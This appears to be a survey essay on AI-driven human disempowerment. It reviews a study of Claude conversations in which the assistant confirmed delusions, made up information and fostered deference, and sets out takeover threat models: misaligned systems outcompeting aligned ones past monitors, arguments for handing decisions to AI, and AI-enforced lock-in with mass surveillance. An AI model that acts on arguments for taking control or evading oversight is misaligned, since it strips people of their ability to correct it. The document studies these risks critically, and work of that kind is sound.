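*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best large-scale evidence on disempowerment in everyday AI use. It analyses 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

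Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that they have false beliefs about it, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Asking for advice or losing a skill does not necessarily count. For example, someone who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars is no less able to live by their values.

A transcript rarely shows a person's real values, so the study mainly measures the potential for disempowerment. A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales. On a test set, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

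Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases in which people handed over moral judgements or personal decisions were rarer, but each kind occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues point out that even low rates add up. An assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of the first kind.

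They also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, people appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In another 0.018%, people had acted in ways that did not seem to reflect their values. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since many people who regret taking advice never go back to tell the chatbot.

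About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software, which made up around 40% of all use.

In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, though the mix of people who send ratings may have changed. Users also gave the moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people may like deferring to an adviser, in which case companies that train AI systems on user ratings could end up encouraging deference.

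### From individual reliance to influence over society

The study is more informative about people's power over their own lives than about humanity's influence over the future. By its definition, even a prisoner can be empowered if he understands his situation and acts on his own values. Everyone in a country could therefore do well on this measure even if nobody's vote made any difference.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI systems that work alone. If these teams are more productive but their work reflects their members' values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while people are still doing some of it. This is plausible, but the study did not measure how such teams perform or whether their work reflects different values from work that people do alone.

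The effect on society also depends on whether AI systems push people in the same direction. Suppose a million people vote in a referendum, and AI advice changes the minds of 1% of them. If half switch each way, the result stays the same. If all 10,000 switch to the same side, the margin changes by 20,000 votes, or two percentage points.

People can also lose power without their goals changing. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a person who takes advice from an AI system. It compares what the person could have achieved alone with what happens when they take the advice, measuring both against their original goals. Under the model's assumptions, as the adviser's influence grows, the person can secure less through their own choices, even if their goals stay the same. A good adviser can make up for some or all of this loss by getting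 them a better result.

There is fairly good evidence that some people let AI make personal decisions for them, and that they often like it. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario requires this willingness, but it also requires institutions to stop depending on people, and chatbot conversations can't show whether that is happening.

### Whether people would fight back

Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that gradual scenarios are implausibly smooth because they leave out how societies react to change. It objects that the feedback in these scenarios only makes things worse. People in them mostly watch as they lose their influence, whereas in history people have often organized, rebelled or changed the rules.

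English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that AI threatens many highly skilled workers, who may be better at organizing than earlier victims of automation. People also tend to resist when they feel someone is taking away their freedom. Jedlička expects conflict between those who depend on the AI industry and those it has harmed, and thinks fear of advanced AI could transform politics before the technology arrives.

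He also doubts that disempowerment would happen everywhere in the same way. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government tightly controls its companies. AI could spread at different speeds in these places and lead to different results.

Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, arguing that firms and countries that refuse to automate will lose to those that do, and that AI could help governments prevent unrest. Duvenaud thinks resistance might also provoke repression. If 30% or 40% of people had no job and plenty of time to block roads, he says, a government that still allowed as much civil disobedience as today would collapse. It would also have less to lose by restricting people's movements, because it would no longer need them to get to work.

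Jedlička is right that the path to disempowerment is unlikely to be smooth and that resistance makes the outcome less certain. But his historical examples are weak evidence that people would win. The machine-breakers did not stop mechanization, and he says their direct impact was often short-lived. He also accepts that some paths may end in disempowerment, and that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power. His critique should make us less confident in the scenario, but he does not say by how much.

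### Whether ownership and votes can outlast labour

Retired people have influence today although they no longer work. They own homes and pensions, and politicians try hard not to lose their votes. Wiblin suggested to Duvenaud that if people owned all the AI systems, they would receive the profits and be richer than ever.

Duvenaud replied that owners have lost out before. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the industrial revolution, but mostly did not share in the new wealth. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. He fears that people could similarly own a vast machine economy on paper without understanding or running it, and that eventually nobody would see much reason to respect their property. However, he thinks the aristocrats ended up only a little poorer in absolute terms, and he can't rule out that people would collect a small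 share of the economy's income forever.

Votes might protect people too. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper about liability for AI agents, considers the worry that its own proposal would speed up disempowerment. It responds that humans will keep the power to vote and regulate AI. It adds that taxes might distort AI systems' behaviour less than people's, which would make redistribution easier. Duvenaud is less hopeful because governments don't let people vote on everything. He says no country held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons. He also worries that people who all live on state benefits from a fixed budget would have reason to silence one another, since more money for one group would mean less for the rest. But he concedes that they could instead campaign together for a bigger budget.

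Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a bargaining model to work out when people can protect themselves without relying on anyone's goodwill. The model describes AI systems that have goals of their own and do not care about people. People can then stay as well off as before AI only if

x < (1 − θ) + γ

Here x is the share of all resources that people need to be as well off as before. θ is the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without human help, so 1 − θ is the fraction it would lose if people stopped helping. γ is the damage people could do to the AI if cooperation broke down, as a fraction of its full output.

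In Mohseni's main formula for human welfare, if resources become fifty times more productive in human hands, x falls to one fiftieth, or 2%, which matches the break-even point in the earlier example. Suppose people can't do the AI any damage, so γ is zero. If the AI could produce 95% of its output without them, their help is worth 5%, and they may be able to get the 2% they need. If it could produce 99% alone, their help is worth only 1%, so they can't bargain for 2%. An AI that doesn't care about people and doesn't need them gains nothing by supporting them, even if growth makes the share they need very small.

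Meeting the condition does not guarantee a good deal, because people can undercut one another. If several identical groups can each supply what the AI needs, competition leaves each with no more than it would get without a deal. A small group that controls something scarce, such as the supply of chips, could therefore keep its influence long after everyone else has lost theirs.

Mohseni assumes but does not show that more capable AI will need people less and that people will be less able to threaten it. If AI remains a tool, the stronger party in the model is whoever controls the AI, and everyone else depends on how much the people in control care about them.

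The comparison with retired people now looks weaker. Working people protect pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves, and human officials and judges enforce the rules. If AI systems replaced these workers, officials and judges, people would keep their property and voting rights only as long as those systems, or whoever directed them, upheld those rights. That could still be a very long time, as Norway's example suggests, especially if the rights are well established while human workers are still needed.

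### Whether aligned AI would protect people

AI systems that do what their users intend might notice that people were losing influence and warn them. They could also represent people who are too slow or too poorly informed to defend their own interests. Kulveit and colleagues similarly propose AI delegates that argue faithfully for people and keep up with a faster world. Almost nobody wants to be disempowered, so it would be odd if people with excellent advisers still drifted into it.

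But a warning only helps people who can act on it. A manager's AI system might tell her, correctly, that replacing her staff will help to leave ordinary people powerless. If she keeps them while her competitors replace theirs, her firm may fail and her staff will lose their jobs anyway. Every manager in the country could receive the same warning and still replace their staff. To avoid this, managers would need an agreement that binds all of them, and countries would need one with each other. AI might help to negotiate and enforce such agreements, although Assadi doubts that it would make coordination easy.

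An AI system is aligned with a particular person or organization. An AI delegate can argue a jobless person's case brilliantly, but a company's delegate can argue just as well and has more to offer in a negotiation.

Users might not choose the systems that warn them, either. Sharma and colleagues tested a model used to score an assistant's answers in Anthropic-style training. It was trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave higher scores to answers with more potential for disempowerment.

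Aligned AI systems would also have to survive competition with misaligned ones. In Mohseni's model, AI systems grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose aligned systems leave 10% of their resources to people and misaligned ones leave nothing. If monitors catch 30% of the misaligned systems and take 30% of the resources of those they catch, the average penalty is 9%. That is less than the 10% aligned systems give up, so the misaligned systems still spread. If the monitors take half of the resources instead, the average penalty is 15% and the misaligned systems die out.

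These replies show that alignment is not enough, as Duvenaud says, but aligned AI would still help, especially early on, while governments and firms need people and would have to listen to them. Duvenaud wants people to use AI to improve forecasting and coordination before they lose that influence.

### The verdict on each reading

On the generation-relative reading, gradual disempowerment is a clear loss of control. People today have some influence over their governments and economies, and in this scenario their grandchildren have less, even if they are much richer. People would also have less say over the long-run future, however little they have now.

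Judged by outcomes, how bad this loss of influence is depends on the alternative we compare it with. People with five times today's resources might well prefer their lives to ours. But if the economy could have grown just as much with people in charge, they have lost the use of nine-tenths of its resources. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an enormous loss of human potential, because AI systems might spend those resources on things that mean nothing to people. Someone who expects people to waste the resources would consider the loss smaller. Absolute disempowerment is much easier to judge, since few people today would choose a future in which their descendants can't afford food.

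Wiblin also raised the possibility that AI systems might do something valuable with the future even if no human endorsed it. Duvenaud considers this unlikely. He would rather let something like today's humans decide, because they could still choose to create such a future if they came to think it was good.

On the potential-based reading, the verdict depends on whether people could ever regain their influence.

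### What would make the loss permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if humanity loses both its influence over civilization's long-term course and every realistic way to restore it. Handing decisions to AI does not by itself meet this definition, because people might still have the right to take the decisions back, something to replace the AI with, and institutions that can make the change.

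Past tyrannies depended on workers and soldiers, who could stop working or turn their weapons on the ruler. Kulveit and colleagues think this limited how badly even the worst governments could behave and how long they could last. If AI replaced the workers and soldiers, people could no longer win back power by refusing to cooperate.

People might also forget how to run things. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that come to treat human deliberation as slow and expensive, and so delegate more and more to AI. People get less practice at making decisions, until they can no longer challenge the ones AI makes. The paper presents this as irreversible, but that seems too strong, because people can relearn lost skills if they have records, teachers and enough time.

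Dependence on AI is probably a bigger obstacle to taking back control than lost skill. Voters might accept a plan that would shrink the economy by a fifth, but no majority would vote for one that would cut off most of the food and electricity. If every plan would do that, the legal right to take back control would be of little use.

The loss would also have to be worldwide. If even one large country kept people in charge and could defend itself, others could learn from it or ask for its help. Jedlička's point about countries taking different paths matters most here. Kulveit and colleagues fear that such a country would become poorer and weaker than its rivals. It might still survive if defence were easy enough or its neighbours left it alone.

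Mohseni recommends making binding arrangements while people can still halt the transition, because later ones will reflect the AI's stronger position. He also recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI systems use still depends on humans. As a more direct test, governments could run a tax office or part of a power grid without AI for a week to see whether people can still manage, much as hospitals test their backup generators.

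## Handing decisions to AI systems that govern well

People who gradually lose their influence may also lose much of what they care about, so it is hard to tell which loss matters more. In a thought experiment that separates the two, AI systems run governments and the economy so well that nearly everyone thinks their own life is going wonderfully, but no human decision could change where civilization is heading. This resembles the benevolent AI's world in the four-world example. Some people would call it a catastrophe, while others think humanity should aim for it.

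### The argument for a handoff

A handoff is a deliberate transfer of the main decisions about the future from humans to AI systems. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes a detailed case for one in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, which Forethought published in its newsletter on 24 June.

He starts from the premise that AI systems could become much better than people at making decisions. Developers can try to make AI systems honest and compassionate, whereas evolution did not design people to be good. AI systems could also become far more intelligent than people, and fast enough to handle a crisis that moves too quickly for any human. He wants humanity to choose systems that reason about ethics and change their values in response to good arguments, because systems that only preserved today's values would also preserve today's moral mistakes.

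His next premise is that nearly all future sentient beings will likely be digital minds (conscious computer programs), because if such minds are possible, someone could make enormous numbers of them. He cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans, but warns against taking the number literally. Humans have often neglected those who differ from them, and most people have never thought about the suffering of wild animals. If they neglected digital minds in the same way, the harm could be immense. He therefore expects a handoff to benefit billions of beings for every human who loses a say.

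The argument also requires that the future would go badly without a handoff. Bentham's Bulldog compares three kinds of world. An optimal world uses its resources according to the right values, and a compromise world uses them according to a compromise among reasonable moral views. An unguided world, like today's, does neither. He guesses that a compromise world has less than 10% of the value of an optimal world, and that an unguided world has less than 10% of the value of a compromise world. He expects a successful handoff to produce an optimal world if there are objective moral truths and a compromise world if there are none. If humans stay in charge, he expects an unguided world.

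He relies on *Better Futures*, a series of essays from Forethought, which argues that a single moral mistake can waste most of what the future could be worth. For example, under one theory in population ethics, only total welfare matters, while under another, an extra happy life is good only if its welfare is above a certain level. The best world according to the second theory might achieve only about 1% of the value possible under the first, and the best world according to the first might be actively bad according to the second. Philosophers who have spent their careers on these questions still disagree.

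Bentham's Bulldog answers the fear that AI systems would end up with alien values by arguing that values will shift anyway. Unless people make a strong effort to guide that shift, he expects the values that spread most efficiently to prevail, and those could be as alien as anything an AI system would choose. The alternative is to lock in current values, which he compares to the ancient Egyptians forcing every later society to share theirs.

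He also proposes a deal in which humans would keep complete control of the solar system and a large share of resources, and could run them according to their present values. AI systems would use the distant regions of space to create as much value as possible. Most people care mainly about what happens near Earth, so he thinks they would give up little that they want. Humans would still give up nearly everything there is, since the sun is one of at least a hundred billion stars in our galaxy alone.

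Bentham's Bulldog does not think today's AI systems are ready. Before a handoff, he wants strong evidence that they have no hidden motives, that they are better at philosophy than the best humans, and that their preferences change only when they find good reasons. He also wants them to have proved themselves on less important work, such as running a company.

### How much rests on guesses

How likely a handoff must be to succeed before it is worth making depends on guesses about value. If the optimal world is worth 100, the compromise world 10, the unguided world 1 and a failed handoff 0, a handoff is better than the unguided world when its chance of success is above 1% if there are moral truths, or 10% if there are none. But a failed handoff could be much worse than nothing, for example if the AI systems filled galaxies with suffering. If failure would be as bad as success would be good,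 the chance of success would have to be above 51% if there are moral truths, or 55% if there are none.

The guesses also compare very good AI systems with humans who have barely improved. People with excellent AI advisers might do far better than people without them. Bentham's Bulldog doubts this because he expects people to ignore advice they dislike, just as many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong go on eating it. He compares a human veto over wise AI systems to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

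But chess players agree on what counts as winning, and anyone can check who won. People would have to hand over moral decisions without a comparable check. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AI systems have become better than the best humans at philosophy. Philosophers could catch bad reasoning, but they would find it harder to judge the conclusions most humans would reject, which matter most to his argument.

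His argument about shifting values shows that values could become strange even without a handoff, but it doesn't show that it makes no difference who is in charge while they change. People whose values had drifted could still reconsider and change course, whereas people under permanent AI rule could not. Values can also change because people reflect on them, which is neither drift nor lock-in.

One way to carry out a handoff, in his view, is to give digital minds political rights, after which they would outvote humans. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, goes further and would accept even unaligned AI systems having some control of the future, as he would with human children. He expects such systems to be conscious and to share human moral concepts. However, if AI systems could vote, a company could copy a loyal one a million times the week before an election, whereas raising a human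 voter takes about eighteen years. Laws could protect digital minds from cruelty without letting whoever makes the most copies win elections.

### Bales's three forms of disempowerment

People under benevolent AI rule would lose some kinds of power and keep others. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three ways in which AI systems could disempower people:

- Domination: AI systems have illegitimate power over people, meaning that they can get people to do things they otherwise would not do.
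- Incapacitation: people lose the ability to build a flourishing life, for example by finding food and shelter, making friends or doing something meaningful.
- Disenfranchisement: humans lose their influence over how civilization develops.

Disenfranchisement in this sense means that humanity as a species loses control over where civilization goes, not that individuals lose the vote. It would not be complete if a single human dictator still decided that direction, although nearly everyone would have no say.

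Power over people can also be legitimate. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players agree to this, and the coach uses the power to help them, so we wouldn't say the coach disempowers them.

Bales writes about AI systems that seize power and do not care whether humans flourish. He mostly sets aside whether disempowerment is bad, though he notes that a cruel dictator losing control is different from a democracy losing it. His distinctions also help describe a handoff that goes well. In the world imagined above, everyone is disenfranchised but nobody is incapacitated. Whether people are also dominated depends on whether the AI systems' power is legitimate.

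Supporters of a handoff could say that the AI systems are like the coach, since people agreed to the arrangement and benefit from it, but basketball players can leave the team. Bentham's Bulldog suspects that having a say is valuable only because it leads to better decisions, and points out that we already elect representatives and don't let children vote. But voters can dismiss their representatives, and children can vote once they grow up.

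### A master who never interferes

The political philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the more powerful party to take account of the other's interests, as the other sees them. The usual example is a slave whose kindly master lets him do whatever he likes. The slave is still unfree, because his master could stop him at any moment. Laws need not make citizens unfree in this way if citizens can effectively contest them.

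In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that people would be unfree under a superintelligent AI however well it treated them, like the pets of a kind owner. A government can have power without dominating its citizens if it has to justify itself to them and they can overthrow it when they are not convinced, but people could not overthrow a superintelligence. Sparrow also expects that people would try to please the AI, and would find it harder to make plans because they would worry about how it might react.

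Sparrow says the AI would dominate people even if developers could guarantee that it would never want to interfere, because it could still harm them if it wanted to. He admits that this case pushes Pettit's idea to its limits. In his view, people would be free only if the AI were unable to act against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could build such a system. Making its motives permanent would also be dangerous, because the AI might be wrong about what people's interests are.

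Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same argument would give people a reason to hope that God does not exist. Even a perfectly good God could interfere in anyone's life, and nobody could overthrow him. This reply is a problem only for people who would like God to exist, but Luck also has an argument that doesn't depend on religion. He imagines that technology and luxury have corrupted humanity, which decides to attack any alien civilization that might become a threat. An AI that cannot act against human interests would have to allow the attacks. Luck thinks the future would be better with an AI that can, because it would stop them.

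Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while something can still stop them from doing great wrong. He compares this to parenting, since parents cannot care for children properly without some power over them. He is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be suited to the role.

His example justifies much less than a handoff. An AI system that stepped in only to prevent an atrocity would be more like a constitutional court than a government. Protecting digital minds might likewise require an AI system that can veto certain human decisions, but not one that makes all of them.

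Pettit's idea applies well to an AI system that merely happens not to interfere, because people would have no assurance that it never will. The idea is less convincing if everyone knows the system is perfectly guaranteed not to interfere, because people would then have no reason to flatter it or worry about their plans. The remaining objection is to having an inferior status, which some people would mind a great deal and others hardly at all.

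### Control over one's own life and over the long run

Non-domination is mainly about choices that people are in a position to make, such as whom to marry or where to live. If Garfinkel is right that no generation really chooses the long-run future, the course of civilization has never been such a choice. The humans in *The Matrix*, which he uses as a comparison, have mainly lost control over their own lives. Under good AI rule, people today could instead keep that control but lose whatever say they have in the long-run future.

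| | Control over one's own life | Control over the long-run future |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherers | Substantial | Almost none |
| Humans in *The Matrix* | Very little | Almost none |
| People today | Varies widely | A little |
| People under AI systems that govern well | Substantial, as long as the AI systems allow it | None |

Much of what makes *The Matrix* frightening is in the first column. Someone who fears AI rule because they picture people as prisoners might therefore object much less to AI systems that left people's private lives alone.

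But most people in the film also believe they are living ordinary lives, so being satisfied doesn't show that people control their lives. To have control, they would also need to know what governs them and be able to refuse what it offers. Bales notes that one way to exercise power is to shape what others want and believe. A sufficiently persuasive AI system could make its own rule popular, so its popularity would be very weak evidence that people are in control.

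### When control over others is wrong

Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, questions whether human control over AI is always worth having. Self-control can be a virtue, but complete control over another person is usually wrong. Controlling an AI system that is purely a tool is generally useful. If the system resembles a person, as a humanoid robot might, wanting complete control over it could be bad in itself. If it is more like an extension of its user, controlling it could count as self-control. Nyholm's "new control problem" is to work out when complete control over AI is clearly good. Chin and colleagues mention a reply by Vacek (2023), who suggests that people should have considerable but limited control over AI systems.

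Nyholm's argument supports part of the case for a handoff. If AI systems are like persons, then humans who can switch them off at will dominate them, just as a superintelligence would dominate humans. But humans could give up that power without letting AI systems rule them, just as citizens of a democracy share a country without controlling one another. So his argument is a reason not to own such systems, but it isn't a reason to let them make all the decisions.

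The same point applies to control over the long-run future, which is partly control over the people who will live in it. Lewis made a similar complaint about generations that shape their descendants. Giving up some of this power would not necessarily be a mistake for a generation, especially if its descendants got it instead.

### Keeping AI a tool

The physicist Anthony Aguirre would avoid these difficulties by not building such AI systems, at least for now. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) calls on governments to prevent companies from building AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He thinks that nobody could control such a system and that it would amount to a second intelligent species. He argues that "the future would belong to it, not us", even if it treated people well.

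He would have companies build "Tool AI" instead, which lacks at least one of those three properties or has it only to a limited degree. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human, explains that human control would require people to stay closely involved in what a system does and not delegate key decisions to it. If a system acts on its own, its developers would have to guarantee limits on what it can do, giving a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. One such reason would be a mathematical proof that a human can shut the system down, but programmers can now prove properties like this only for fairly short programs.

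Aguirre accepts that this approach would delay cures for diseases, and considers that a real drawback. But he argues that almost everyone will still get the benefits of superintelligence if people wait until they can build it safely, and that everyone could lose everything if they rush.

Aguirre writes that people may eventually choose to build more independent systems that act like wise benefactors, but that they should do so only once they know how to do it safely and humanity as a whole has deliberately made that decision. Bentham's Bulldog also wants evidence of alignment and a long period of testing. They differ more over delay, because Bentham's Bulldog worries that measures to prevent a handoff in the short term would make it less likely ever to happen.

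Whether to delay handing decisions to AI systems depends heavily on the risk that waiting would prevent the handoff altogether. In an example with invented numbers, a handoff soon has a 60% chance of success, while waiting a century raises this to 90% but loses 1% of the possible value. If a failed handoff, or none at all, is worth nothing, then waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89% of the possible value, compared with 60% for acting soon. Waiting is therefore better unless the chance that it prevents the handoff is more than about one in three.

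Tools also don't guarantee that most people will have control. If ten executives controlled the most powerful tools, the tools would mainly increase their power. Keep The Future Human acknowledges this danger and proposes public ownership of large shares in AI companies, as well as AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users first. And if one country builds superintelligence anyway, the others can't keep humans in control by themselves. Aguirre thinks the few companies that make specialized AI chips could help governments enforce limits, but he expects lasting safety to require international agreements.

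### Revocable, permanent and unchosen transfers

Whether people lose control when AI systems take over the main decisions depends on how the transfer happens. The verdicts in this table assume that the AI systems govern equally well in every case.

| Transfer | What happens to control | Outcome-based loss? | Generation-relative loss? | Potential-based loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can revoke it | They still exercise it | No | No, if revoking stays practical | No |
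| People choose it once and for good | They exercise it once and transfer it, and later people have none | No | Yes | No, because people used their chance |
| Nobody chose it | People lose it | No | Yes | Yes, if nobody can undo it |

People who hand decisions to AI systems but can take them back are like a company owner who lets a manager run the business but can dismiss her. The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could even increase people's effective control. This makes sense if people still set the goals and AI systems are better at achieving them, but much less sense if the AI systems also set the goals.

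To use their right to revoke the handoff, people also need honest information about what the AI systems are doing, some way to manage without them, and AI systems that actually step aside. Bentham's Bulldog recommends that, if a handoff happens early, there be a legal process for taking back control, similar to a constitutional convention. This fits awkwardly with the rest of his argument, because he expects humans to oppose many of the most valuable decisions. People would therefore be most likely to revoke the handoff when he thought it was doing the most good. If they had a 5% chance of revoking it in each decade, it would have about a 36% chance of lasting two centuries. Whether that is a flaw or a safeguard depends on how often people would be right to object.

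If people choose to hand decisions to AI systems permanently, how much control they exercise by doing so depends partly on what they want. Someone who wants AI systems to do whatever is best, whatever that turns out to be, may reliably get that from a handoff. But an environmentalist who wants to preserve forests can't rely on it, because the AI systems might decide that something else matters more. Bentham's Bulldog replies that if she would care about something else after thinking more carefully, she already has a reason to care about it. She might change her goal in response, but she still wouldn't control what happens to the forests.

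He also asks why giving AI systems power that might later return to humans should be riskier than leaving it with humans, who might later lose it to AI systems. One answer is that humans could still hand over power later, but could get it back from a superintelligence only if the superintelligence agreed. Even a sincere promise to return power might not last, since he wants these systems to change their values as they reflect.

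Who makes the choice also matters. If one company or government handed over the future, nearly everyone else would lose control without having exercised it. To prevent this, Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments could hand over power only if leading AI systems from several companies agree on a plan. This would make it harder for one company to serve its own interests, although systems trained on similar data might agree on a mistaken plan.

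In the remaining case, competition leads firms and governments to pass decisions to AI systems until humans make none of the important ones. If the result is so good that many people would have chosen it, this is not an evolutionary future in Assadi's sense. But if nobody chose the AI systems' values, humans had no control over the outcome and were lucky that the systems governed well.

Bentham's Bulldog is fairly relaxed about a gradual transfer of power to morally careful AI systems. Each generation already passes power to the next without deciding to. But he expects that even a gradual transfer would eventually require a specific decision, such as whether to give AI systems control of the legal system. People would then have at least one chance to refuse, if they recognized the decision and could still manage without the AI systems.

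## One generation using AI to fix its values for good

Bentham's Bulldog wants to hand decisions to AI systems that change their values as they reflect. A generation could instead build AI systems whose values never change and use them to enforce its own values on all later generations. That generation would have far more control over the long-run future than any before it, and its descendants would have almost none. This is the lock-in world in the four-world example, where the span falls from 80 to 0.

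Written constitutions have always depended on people to enforce them. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes the most detailed argument that AI could change this. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Once AGI exists, the paper argues, people could build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The paper mainly claims that this would be feasible, and says much less about how likely it is.

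### Storing values

Founders who want their values to govern the distant future need a record of those values. A written record leaves out too much, because later readers can't ask about new cases. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a new technology, for example. But an AI system could spend a long time learning how the founders would apply their principles in unusual cases, and later generations could consult it. If brain emulation worked, the founders could leave behind emulations of themselves.

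Computer files can be damaged, but people can keep several copies and, where the copies differ, go by the majority. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of being wrong. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong is about 0.03%, and with five it is about 0.001%. A similar method protects computations. The extra work per step grows slowly as computations get longer, so one with a trillion steps needs only about twice as much extra work per step as one with a million.

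This works only if the errors are independent. A meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy on it, so the founders would also have to keep copies in many places. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all. Finnveden and colleagues consider this part of their argument solid, which seems right.

### Building AI systems that stay loyal

Even if the record is perfect, someone has to act on it. Institutions today rely on people, who also care about their own safety and status. Developers might be able to make AI systems that pursue only the institution's goal. They could test these systems in simulated emergencies and perhaps inspect their reasoning directly.

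Nobody yet knows how to align very capable AI systems reliably. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem, because AI at about human level would be enough and its values could differ slightly from the founders'. A government without rivals could also use slow and expensive alignment methods, since it could ban unaligned systems that would outcompete its own. If developers fail even at this easier version, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world.

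An AI system that starts out loyal might not stay loyal. It has to learn about the world to do its job, and what it learns could change its goals. The institution could guard against this by keeping untouched copies of the original system. When a difficult case came up, it would start several fresh copies, explain the case to each in a different way, and compare their judgements. It could also reset ordinary systems often and have others supervise them. The philosopher William MacAskill restates the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), where he compares consulting the copies to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

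Comparing copies is a good defence against random drift, but it can fail if an argument changes every copy's mind in the same way. To prevent this, the institution could try to keep its systems from encountering such an argument. A very cautious institution could ban philosophy, or stop technological and social change altogether. Its values might then survive even if they were incoherent, because nobody would be allowed to examine them.

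Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate practically all internal drift. They are less certain of this step than of the others, and admit they cannot identify every possible source of drift. Their caution seems right, because nobody has kept a general-purpose AI system loyal for even a century, and small failures could matter a great deal over a million years.

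### Defending the institution

The last step assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic power. Ord has estimated the existential risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 this century. An institution that faced that risk every century would have about a 37% chance of lasting a million years. But AI systems would be harder to wipe out than people. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions mainly threaten humanity through dust that blocks sunlight and kills crops, whereas AI systems could run on nuclear power. If the risk were a hundred times lower, the chance of lasting a million years would be about 99%.

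The institution would also have to stop people from overthrowing it. In the extreme case, it could assign an AI system to watch each person all the time. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain or more. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. If the price fell by a factor of 100, it would cost about $7 trillion a year, which a much richer world could easily afford.

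Much less surveillance might be enough. The institution would mainly have to prevent anyone from making weapons of mass destruction, building up a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. People could otherwise read and say what they liked, because the AI systems that kept the institution in power would not act on calls for rebellion.

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that such an arrangement could last for millions of years on Earth, because an institution there could halt all change. To last much longer, the institution would have to leave Earth, since most complex life is expected to die out in one or two billion years as the sun changes. They think there is at least a 20% chance that a trillion-year arrangement is feasible, and that it is more likely than not to be feasible if alien civilizations do not interfere.

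Alien civilizations are the biggest outside threat they identify, but humanity will probably not meet one for billions of years. The institution would also end when usable resources ran out. Their main nearer-term worry about defence is cybersecurity, because a very centralized world might be vulnerable to an attack that a decentralized one could survive. The institution might also have to suppress AI systems better than its own if those were harder to control.

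### Why earlier regimes did not last

Many earlier rulers wanted to control the distant future and failed. AI would remove some of the reasons for this but not others.

| Why regimes fell or changed | Example | What AI could change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders died and their successors disagreed | The Soviet Union and communist China | Leaders or AI systems that do not age could stay in charge | Leaders could change their minds or quarrel |
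| Soldiers and officials switched sides | Many coups and revolutions | Loyal AI systems could replace them | The systems could have hidden flaws |
| Foreign rivals intervened | Nazi Germany, defeated after 12 years | One country could get far ahead, or rivals could unite | Rivals could have advanced AI too |
| New technology favoured other values | The printing press, which helped Protestantism spread | Inventions would eventually run out | There could be great upheaval first |

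It is unclear how much it would matter if leaders stopped dying of old age. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues cite, indicates that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Most dictators apparently lose power in other ways first.

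MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s, so that every member of the Politburo, the police and the army was Stalin. Such a regime might not be very stable. Finnveden and colleagues point out that human goals are partly selfish, so each copy would care about its own happiness and the copies could come into conflict. Each copy would also believe that he should be in charge, so an army of them would not be very obedient. Stalin would be safer with an AI system built to serve only him.

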